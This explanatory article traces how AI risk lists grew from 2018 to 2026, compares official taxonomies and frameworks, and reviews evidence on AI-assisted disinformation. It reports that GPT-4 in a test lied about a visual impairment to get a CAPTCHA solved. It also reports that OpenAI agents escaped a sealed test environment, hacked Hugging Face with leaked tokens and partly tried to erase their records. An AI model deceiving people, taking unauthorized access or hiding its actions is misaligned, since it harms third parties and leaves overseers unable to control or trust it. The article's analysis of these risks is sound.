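# The growing list of AI risks, from misinformation to cybercrime and manipulation, and whether they compound when AI systems are combined

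## In what order did the risks of language models come to notice?

A language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from large amounts of text and responds to text with text, computer code or commands. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Developers can also have a language model pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and they call the result an agent. Researchers, police agencies and AI companies have listed the dangers of such systems since about 2018. Their first worry about language models in particular was fake text. Fraud, hacking and manipulation followed, and by spring 2023 some critics were warning about AI systems that direct other AI systems.

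Several words in these lists are easy to mix up. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive, such as a wrong drug dose from a chatbot. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to deceive, as when a campaign uses the same chatbot to write a thousand false posts about a vaccine. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons, and it can consist entirely of true statements. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A more accurate model will make fewer mistakes about drug doses, but it may be just as useful to a propagandist.

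### From forecasts to a taxonomy, 2018 to 2021

Researchers surveyed the misuse of AI before language models could write a convincing page. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford on AI safety, drones, computer security and counterterrorism, and covered only technology that already existed or looked plausible within five years. The recent progress it described was largely in images and sound. In about five years, the best image-recognition systems had improved from labelling about 70% of pictures correctly on a standard test to 98%, above the human score of 95%. Other programs generated faces that looked nearly photographic, and companies were starting to sell software that imitated individual voices.

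Brundage and colleagues' central argument was that AI could reduce the labour an attack requires. Attackers usually have to choose between reaching many people and fooling each one well. An ordinary phishing email, which tries to trick its reader into giving up a password or money, goes out to everyone in the same form and succeeds through volume. "Spear phishing" works better because the attacker researches each victim and writes a message to suit, but that takes hours of skilled work. If software does the research and writing, more people can mount such attacks, each attacker can mount more of them, and it becomes worthwhile to target people who previously weren't worth the effort. Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to digital security, physical security (drones, for example) and political security, where they expected personalised disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts.

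*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) acknowledged that it had little evidence of actual harm. It identified no publicly documented attack that used AI and cited only demonstrations by security researchers, such as a ZeroFox system that wrote tweets to match each target's interests and drew a high rate of clicks. It added that investigators might struggle to tell AI from human labour in a successful attack. It deliberately left out the dangers that arise when actors with no malicious intent interact, such as a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons react too fast, though it called such threats real and urgent.

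A year later fake text became a practical problem for OpenAI, which had trained a model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening for a page or more. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way, without having been trained for those tasks. This generality was new, and it meant that one system could imitate a news story, a product review or an abusive post, depending on the first few lines it received. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI reported that roughly half of the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and acknowledged errors such as descriptions of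 fires burning under water.

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and published a version less than a tenth of that size. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, who said that the model was nothing special and that the company wanted media attention. In May OpenAI moved to a "staged release", as MIT Technology Review noted at the time. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

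*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned in those nine months. Its staff had monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and judged that those people lacked the skill to do much. Students elsewhere had replicated the model, so withholding it was becoming less useful. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

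In the short run, this was a false alarm. But Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the monitoring could not reach the groups with the most resources, such as state-backed hackers. They also gave practical reasons for the apparent lack of misuse. Producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision, and no simple public tool existed. They warned that an easy interface would let unskilled people do harm, and they expected somebody to build one eventually, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT three years later.

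By 2021 OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was in use and a coding assistant based on it had appeared. That year, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-like conversation, and effects on jobs, access and the environment. The paper labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Misinformation, including in medicine and law, was labelled observed, while disinformation, fraud, help with cyberattacks and the manipulation of users were only anticipated.

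Errors became common before malicious uses did because of how the models worked. A language model estimates how likely a piece of text is, and likelihood is a poor guide to truth. Weidinger and colleagues gave a simple example: a model that has read only the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may well find "Leila owns a cat" plausible. Such errors were already common and didn't require a malicious user. Malicious uses still faced obstacles. Mass email was already cheap, so a scammer would gain mainly from a model that could keep up the conversation once a victim replied, which people were then doing by hand. Computer code from the models needed human correction. The evidence for manipulation came from small experiments, including a 2017 study in which negotiating programs learned to deceive because deception helped them reach their goals.

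Weidinger and colleagues suggested in their taxonomy that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. This argument has lasted better than the taxonomy's labels. Suppose, for illustration, that people act without checking on 1% of the less accurate model's answers and 90% of the more accurate model's. Out of 1,000 answers from each, they would act on 5 errors from the less accurate model (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01) and 9 from the more accurate one (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.9). The result depends on trust growing faster than errors shrink, which Weidinger and colleagues thought likely but did not measure.

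### A list that grew within weeks

The pace changed after ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, commented publicly on nearly every development, and his statements show how the list grew. Twelve days after the chatbot's release, Marcus (2022), in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, was concerned above all with misinformation. He attributed the threat to three factors in combination: the models constantly made errors, anyone could automate them, and they cost almost nothing to run. He wrote that Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 American election, while a custom language model now cost less than half a million to own outright. He argued that the errors were no drawback for propagandists who want to spread confusion. His best evidence concerned accidents and nuisance. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer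 site for programmers, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were wrong. He discussed scam artists in a short paragraph near the end.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model's safety document, called a system card, described a test in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the person asked whether they were dealing with a bot, the model claimed to have a visual impairment, according to TwinMind's *The Urgent Risks of Runaway AI*, a machine-made summary of a talk in which Marcus retold the episode. A single exchange in a test shows that such a trick can work, but not how often it would. This deception differed from a fake news story in that the false claim answered one person's suspicion during a conversation and was used to get past a barrier meant to stop machines.

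Europol, the European Union's police agency, published its own warning, *ChatGPT* (2023), on 27 March because the public now had the tool. Little in the report depended on a new technical ability. Europol's Innovation Lab had held workshops in which experts tried out criminal uses of ChatGPT, as eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement* explained. They tested GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4. The experts worried about fraud and impersonation, since the model could write fluently and copy a particular person's style, and about propaganda, since it produced plausible text quickly and in quantity. They also worried that a would-be criminal with little technical knowledge could get it to write malicious code, a concern summarised in Piracy Monitor's *Europol sees potential for ChatGPT AI to aid fraud*. The workshops showed what ChatGPT would produce when experts asked, but did not count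 actual crimes.

Within a day, Marcus discussed both the police report and the CAPTCHA in an essay. Crime, which had been last on his list of risks, was now in the middle.

At the end of March, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a program that used an existing model, GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 to break it into sub-tasks and choose a first action, such as a web search or a piece of code. The program carried out the action, fed the result back to the model and prompted it for the next step. This cycle continued until the model's output indicated that the goal was complete or the user stopped it. Because the model's own output became its next instruction, AutoGPT could run with a person checking only now and then, whereas a chatbot waits for a person after every answer.

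In his TED talk that April, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), Marcus added AutoGPT, in which one AI system controls another, to his list of risks. According to TwinMind's account, it came last, after deliberate misinformation, accidental misinformation, bias, the rapid design of chemical weapons and the CAPTCHA. He thought that scam artists might use such arrangements to deceive millions of people at once, perhaps within months. In early May he gave a different reason for concern in *This is the teenage phase of AI* (2023), an interview with the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. He said that one bot was making another write code without understanding security, and that the code would be full of holes.

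The fraud and the insecure code are separate dangers, because better AI systems make the fraud worse but should make the code safer. The fraud also needs a criminal from the start, while the code involves one only if somebody exploits it. "One AI controlling another" is a loose description of AutoGPT, where the same model could play both parts in turn. It matters more that each step relies on the output of the previous one, possibly without anyone checking it. The talk did not settle whether mistakes then multiply, which is a question of arithmetic and evidence.

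On 16 May Marcus testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In the published remarks, *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, he raised concerns about AutoGPT's direct internet access, ability to write source code and greater automation, and he predicted that criminals would create "counterfeit people". He also warned that chatbots would shape users' opinions without their noticing, through choices about training data that the public never sees.

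In five months, one critic's list went from unreliable text to automated fraud and machines that direct other machines. Much of that growth came from increased attention to risks that researchers had already described. Brundage and colleagues had described automated spear phishing in 2018, and Weidinger and colleagues had covered scams, malicious code and manipulation in 2021. ChatGPT made the same things possible for anyone with a browser. The new developments in spring 2023 were a widely reported case of a language model deceiving a person to complete a task, and a popular program in which a model set its own next steps. Neither had yet done measurable harm.

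### The argument about access

Many people who worried about AI in 2023 were thinking instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a human across the board, or of a superintelligence beyond that. Marcus's *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published the day after Europol's report, argued that AI could do serious harm without either. People of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of disasters when they had power, which often comes down to access; an idiot with the nuclear codes could do more damage than a genius without them. He therefore thought the near-term worry should be "mediocre AI", his term for unreliable systems that very many people use and that are connected to the rest of the world. Language models' faults had hardly mattered while the models were a laboratory curiosity, but now criminals knew about the models and companies were racing to connect them to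 other software. One startup, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let models operate more or less any program.

The argument shows that a person can doubt that superintelligence is near, as Marcus did, and still have good reason to worry. It is weaker as a forecast. Marcus suggested that terrorists with language models might bring about a nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic, but the Europol findings he quoted concern better phishing, impersonation, propaganda and easier information-gathering. He conceded that nobody knew how likely such outcomes were, and he called the 1% figure he had floated on Twitter a thought experiment. One critic, the Google researcher Dan Brickley, asked where AI ranked among the world's other dangers. Marcus replied that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer and doctors should treat it anyway. His reply gives a reason to pay some attention to AI but little help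 in deciding how much. In June he called the threat of extinction possibly "overblown", as the Taipei Times (2023) reported, and named poor control over AI systems as the more general problem.

All this rested on the assumption that the models themselves could not do very much. The models of early 2023 invented facts and lost track of what they were doing, and Marcus regarded the whole approach as an "off-ramp" from the road to general intelligence. Any great harm would therefore have to come from how widely people used the models and what people connected them to. Under those conditions, it was reasonable to hold intelligence fixed and look only at access.

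Marcus's assumption that the danger comes from weak systems is less reasonable now, because the leading models of 2026 are no longer mediocre at programming or breaking into computers. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* keeps his point about general intelligence but drops this assumption. In its version of the argument, the first society-wide dangers come from systems that are superhuman in one harmful skill and mediocre at everything else.

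*Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Brangham and Norris's report for the American broadcaster PBS on 31 August 2026, covers events that are harder to reconcile with the original version. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were being tested in a supposedly sealed environment, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Some tried to delete the records of what they had done. Marcus, the guest on the programme, agreed that the systems had become stronger and said that developers now run them in loops that repeat an attempt until it succeeds, which is AutoGPT's basic design with far better models. He still thought they were "fundamentally not actually that smart", since an instruction not to steal credentials does not reliably stop them from doing it. He mainly criticised OpenAI for failing to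 watch them.

The escape supports his warning about control, but it fits less well with the idea that access matters and intelligence does not. In 2023 a language model had only the access people chose to give it. In a message that Marcus read on air, one of the agents described an attack on Hugging Face with leaked login tokens and called it "arguably unauthorized". Those agents were skilled enough to take access that nobody had granted, so a developer can no longer assume that a model's access will stay fixed as its abilities improve.

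## What do today's official risk lists track, and where do they disagree?

By 2024 researchers, companies and public bodies had drawn up dozens of lists like Weidinger and colleagues', but the lists were inconsistent. Two of them might both include "privacy" but use the word for different harms. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to merge them into one catalogue. Regulators and AI companies also wrote much shorter lists to decide which dangers a company must check for in a new model. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons appear on all the main lists. Not all of them include persuasion, and few lists cover harm that arises when AI systems act on one another.

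### How MIT merged the lists

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles risks from existing classifications and does not look for new ones. In April 2024 the researchers searched a large index of academic papers and seven servers for unpublished ones, then followed up references and asked experts for missing documents. This produced 17,288 documents. Software that learned from the researchers' early choices put the documents most likely to be relevant first, and the team stopped screening after 7,945, when relevant ones had stopped appearing. They read 91 in full and kept 43, from which they extracted 777 risks. They excluded anything not in English and anything limited to one country, industry or type of risk, so a study of AI fraud alone would not have qualified.

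Two taxonomies sort these risks. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by what causes the harm (a human, an AI system or something else), whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy classifies risks by type of harm, under seven headings: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. For example, a propagandist who uses a chatbot to write fake news is a human causing harm intentionally after deployment, which falls under malicious actors and misuse. If a chatbot invents a drug dose, the AI system causes the harm unintentionally after deployment, and the risk falls under misinformation.

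Slattery and colleagues based the first draft of their domain taxonomy on a 2022 version of Weidinger's 2021 DeepMind list. They tried to sort risks into its six areas and changed the taxonomy where risks did not fit. The six areas had no good place for technical failures, attacks on AI systems themselves, or races between developers. Some of the resulting divisions could easily have been different. For example, lethal autonomous weapons had their own subdomain in an early draft but share one with cyberattacks in the final version.

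The first public version, in August 2024, had 23 subdomains, none of them about groups of AI systems. The April 2025 update added multi-agent risks as the 24th, two years after Marcus had added AutoGPT to his own list. The team had kept asking experts for missing documents and received, among others, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025). According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced that work, most research and policy discussion had focused on single agents or less advanced AI. The new subdomain covers conflict and collusion between agents, as well as "cascading failures", the closest the catalogue comes to mistakes that pass down a chain of models. Only 5% of the documents mentioned multi-agent risks.

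The MIT AI Risk Repository has kept growing. Its *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks in December 2025, and its *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now puts the total at more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, still grouped into 24 subdomains.

These numbers reflect what people have written about AI. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that the first version attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. After the team added 22 documents, the shares were 41% and 39%, which doesn't mean that AI had become less dangerous. The coders also followed each author's wording, so they attributed a risk described as something "the model generates" to AI even if the author blamed its developers. The number of entries depends on how finely an author divides a subject. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the risks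 and unfair discrimination for 6%, although nearly twice as many documents discuss discrimination.

### Two shorter lists and two meanings of "systemic"

The International AI Safety Report began as a project of the governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition, published in February 2026, had a panel of advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, though an independent team wrote it and no government has to agree with it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, discuss eight risks in three groups:

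- **Malicious use:** criminal uses of AI-generated content, such as scams and blackmail; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems; loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market; threats to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking.

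Bengio and colleagues also describe the evidence for each risk, which the MIT catalogue does not. They found that scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. They reported no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Their evidence stops at December 2025, so it does not include the escape of OpenAI's agents that PBS covered in August 2026.

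The list is short partly because it covers a narrower subject than the 2025 edition, which also included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The new edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and leaves the broader effects to other bodies, including a scientific panel at the United Nations. The lack of a section on bias therefore doesn't mean that the experts examined bias and found it unimportant. Multi-agent risks don't have a section either, although Bengio and colleagues warn, under reliability, that people have less chance to step in when an agent makes a mistake.

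The European Union's list appears in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the code's chairs explained on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Those providers must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company estimates how likely and severe the harm would be and decides whether that is acceptable. If not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

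The four named risks are a minimum. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a second, open-ended part of the code, under which companies must look for other dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, such as major accidents or harm to democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each could come about. A company could use this part to examine multi-agent failures, but the four named risks don't require it to. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also states that the chapter applies to model providers and not to AI systems, although it asks providers to take context into account. If a business connects models from three companies, each company may have carefully assessed its own model while no one has assessed the combination.

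These two documents define "systemic risk" differently, so a count of the official lists that include it would combine different things. In the international report by Bengio and colleagues, a systemic risk results from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy. In EU law, it is a risk of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model, however that harm comes about. A devastating cyberattack by one criminal group is therefore a systemic risk under EU law, but the international report classes it as "malicious use". Gradual job losses are systemic in the international report but are not among the EU's four systemic risks.

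### The disagreement over persuasion

Persuasion is hard to find in the MIT catalogue because it is spread across several categories. Propaganda campaigns come under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", while a scam aimed at one person comes under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Users' excessive trust in a chatbot comes under overreliance, and a model's skill at persuasion counts as a "dangerous capability". This does little harm in a database, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know which of these it should measure, and two leading companies reached opposite decisions within six months.

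OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it needs before releasing a model that has them. The first version, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, and the tracked categories became biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI said it would track a risk only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

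Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. These levels are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company defined harmful manipulation as the misuse of a model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. It said the addition built on its research into how AI systems manipulate people and how to test for it.

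The companies may largely agree on the facts. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-written material can change minds as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that its use for manipulation is not yet widespread in the real world. A company planning for sudden catastrophes could see this as a reason to leave persuasion off its list, since opinions usually shift slowly and people can change them back, while a company trying to catch dangerous abilities before they spread could see it as a reason to start measuring persuasion now.

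The practical drawback of OpenAI's choice is that it moves much of the work from testing the model before release to policing its users afterwards. Investigators can find a propaganda campaign because somebody runs it from a set of accounts. But when chatbots shape their own users' opinions unnoticed, the danger Marcus described to the Senate, there is no suspicious account to ban. OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave may help with that, but they don't measure how persuasive the models are. The European code partly closes this gap, because OpenAI and Google have both signed it and so agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe, whatever their own frameworks track.

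### Are long lists useful?

The best argument for long lists is that short ones leave out risks. The documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed mentioned an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough mentioned 19. In MIT CSAIL's announcement of the project, Slattery worried that decision-makers who consult incomplete lists may develop "collective blind spots". Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, called the repository a "comprehensive checklist" that could show when everyone was focusing on one risk and ignoring another of similar importance.

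The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, has already used the checklist to find gaps of this kind. It compared laws and other governance documents with the 24 subdomains and found that the documents cover security, privacy and transparency comparatively well, but multi-agent risks, the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power less well. According to the initiative's *About Us* page, the governance company Credo AI also drew on the repository to build a tool that links more than 80 risk scenarios to over 100 controls.

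An entry in the repository shows only that somebody has proposed a risk. Of the 65 documents in the 2025 version, only eight explicitly defined "risk", and 25 gave no real account of how their authors compiled their lists. Slattery and colleagues caution that including a risk does not endorse it, and that the database does not show how likely or large a risk is, or how it interacts with others. A company that gave all 1,700 entries equal attention would use its time poorly, and a company could appear diligent by choosing a few dozen easy ones.

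The classification also hides connections between risks. When a risk belonged to several subdomains, the coders put it only in the most relevant one. AI-generated disinformation, for example, involves both a polluted supply of information and a malicious actor, but it gets one label. This keeps the database tidy but removes the links needed to study whether one category of harm makes another worse.

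Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to supply the missing ranking. They recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts estimated how much harm each of the 24 risks would do over five years. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the five risks with the highest average severity if organisations and governments took no additional measures:

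| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order within this table means very little, because the averages differ by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and the intervals overlap. Two of the rows also cover some of the same risks, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

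The ranking also changes with the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts which three risks worried them most, "disinformation and influence" came third, although it was not among the five most severe. Overreliance on AI came eighth for worry and twentieth for severity. The experts' split over influence is much like the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because its importance depends on whether the question is about concern or the scale of harm.

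The percentages need even more caution. Most of the experts work on AI risk, and they rated severity only in their own specialities, where they may be unusually worried. They are not trained forecasters, who tend to give lower odds of extreme outcomes. The definition of catastrophe also covers very different events, so a risk could qualify through expensive fraud without killing anyone. In pilot tests the financial threshold was $10 billion, but the researchers raised it because some AI harms were already costing more than that each year. The study is better evidence that informed people take many of these risks seriously than that any one of them has a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe.

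The total danger depends on how the risks are correlated, which a ranking doesn't show. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Suppose it were exactly 10% for each of those 18. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the catastrophes could only happen together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this joint probability, but thought that catastrophes were probably correlated.

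## How much has AI changed disinformation?

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put false information among the five most severe risks from AI. Its known effects in actual campaigns are more modest. AI has made disinformation much cheaper to produce and has helped some propagandists look respectable. It has helped them much less in reaching an audience, and nobody has shown that it changed the result of a US national election.

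### From a false story to a vote

In 2023 a Russian influence operation (an organised, usually covert campaign to change what a public believes or does) spread a story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. For the story to achieve anything, somebody had to invent it and write it up (production), and the campaign had to put it in front of people (distribution) and get them to accept it (belief). Some of those people then had to act differently as a result, such as by voting against a candidate who supports aid to Ukraine (action).

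A campaign can fail at any of these stages. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 people in the target country see a story, 1 in 10 of those believe it, and 1 in 10 believers act on it. The story then changes the behaviour of 1 person in 10,000. Writing ten times as many stories may barely change that figure if the same few people see them.

AI saves the most labour in production. At the height of its work on the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about two and a half items per person per week, and a language model can write that many items for the whole team in an afternoon. Video has also become cheaper to make. The campaign ad maker Fred Davis estimated that a scene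 that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

Distributing disinformation is harder to automate than producing it. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI gave these campaigns more volume and better translations, but that they still struggled to get their material to people in a credible way.

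AI may help propagandists make false claims more believable through repetition. People are more likely to think a statement is true if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Propagandists already exploit this by posting the same message from many accounts, a tactic that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls "CopyPasta". A language model can reword each copy so that the messages look like the views of separate people. Chatbots can also persuade people directly in conversation. There is little sign that AI has made it any easier to move people from belief to action.

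### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best field evidence comes from DCWeekly.org, a site in the same Russian operation that pushed the yacht story. It posed as an American news outlet, and its journalists were fictional. Most of its articles were filler from other publications, which made the site look like a working newspaper when it ran an invented story. Until September 2023 its operators copied the filler almost word for word. Then they started rewriting it with OpenAI's GPT-3. They published some articles with the model's notes still attached, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light.

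Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used those slips to date the change to about 20 September 2023. They then compared the site before and after that date, using 22,889 articles from April to November. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had been unusually quiet in the two months before the change, so they used the busier period before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative.

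The operators also widened their sources. Before using AI, they relied on a few fiercely partisan sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. With AI, they could add cynicism about Washington to a Fox News report or translate a story from Russian state media. Wack and colleagues measured each article's mix of topics with entropy, which is higher when the content is spread more evenly over the 28 topics in their model. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles became more mixed, but this is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics.

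In a survey experiment, the articles from the AI period were as persuasive as the earlier ones, and readers found the site no less credible. Human journalists and commentators had written most of the earlier articles, so the model matched professional partisan writing in persuasiveness while the site published far more articles.

Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, and the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October gave any news site more to write about. Copying and pasting was already nearly free, so the main benefit of AI to the operators seems to have been text that a search engine would not expose as stolen, with the slant they wanted, from a wider range of sources. None of this shows how many people read the rewritten articles. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the yacht story, and so did members of Congress, but Wack and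 colleagues describe it as carefully crafted and the rewritten articles as a backdrop to it.

### What OpenAI can see of its own users

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had banned accounts behind two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. It rated them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, from 1 to 6. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* reported that the Russian campaign reached Category 5, the highest OpenAI had recorded in its own investigations, and the Iranian one reached Category 4.

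The Russian campaign owed little of its reach to AI. Its operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and hired local people who did not know whom they were working for. Those employees produced most of its original content, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. In one report, they described posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news outlet covered one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

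The Iranian campaign used AI more directly. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and draft the emails pitching them to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of political comments for social media, but OpenAI found little evidence that many people engaged with them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

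Small audiences are common in OpenAI's other cases. The main X account of "Newstop Africa", a Russian operation with an AI newsreader, had 172 followers in August 2025, and OpenAI found that none of its posts had more than four retweets. A Chinese campaign that OpenAI described in June 2026 stayed in Category 1, and most of its posts got little or no response.

A company's report on its own users is good evidence of how propagandists work. OpenAI can read their prompts, while outside researchers like Wack see one only when a careless operator publishes it. Such a report is much weaker evidence of how common these campaigns are. OpenAI cannot see operators who use only other companies' models or run an open model on their own computers, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that one operator may use different models at different points in the work. The campaigns OpenAI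 catches may also be the clumsier ones. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and worked on the DC Weekly study, told KJZZ that the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut helped get them caught.

Prompts also cannot show what a campaign achieved. The Russian operators exaggerated to their superiors and asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI could not corroborate all the operators' claims, and it did not disclose how many accounts it had banned. It also has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant and in its product appearing to do little harm.

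Outsiders can sometimes check part of the story. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one of the school events took place. OpenAI also exposed another Russian front, the International Burke Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* later reported that at least three of the council's current and former experts appeared on the institute's website, and that none of them had heard of the institute. OpenAI judged that this campaign also reached relatively small audiences.

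### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Many people expected AI to do serious damage to the 2024 American election. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts warned that deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio or video of things that never happened) and invented evidence of fraud would flood the country in the supposed "first AI election". Most American adults feared that AI would increase the spread of false information during the campaign, according to a poll reported by Fortune (2024). There had already been one alarming case in January 2024, when someone used automated calls imitating President Biden's voice to try to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary.

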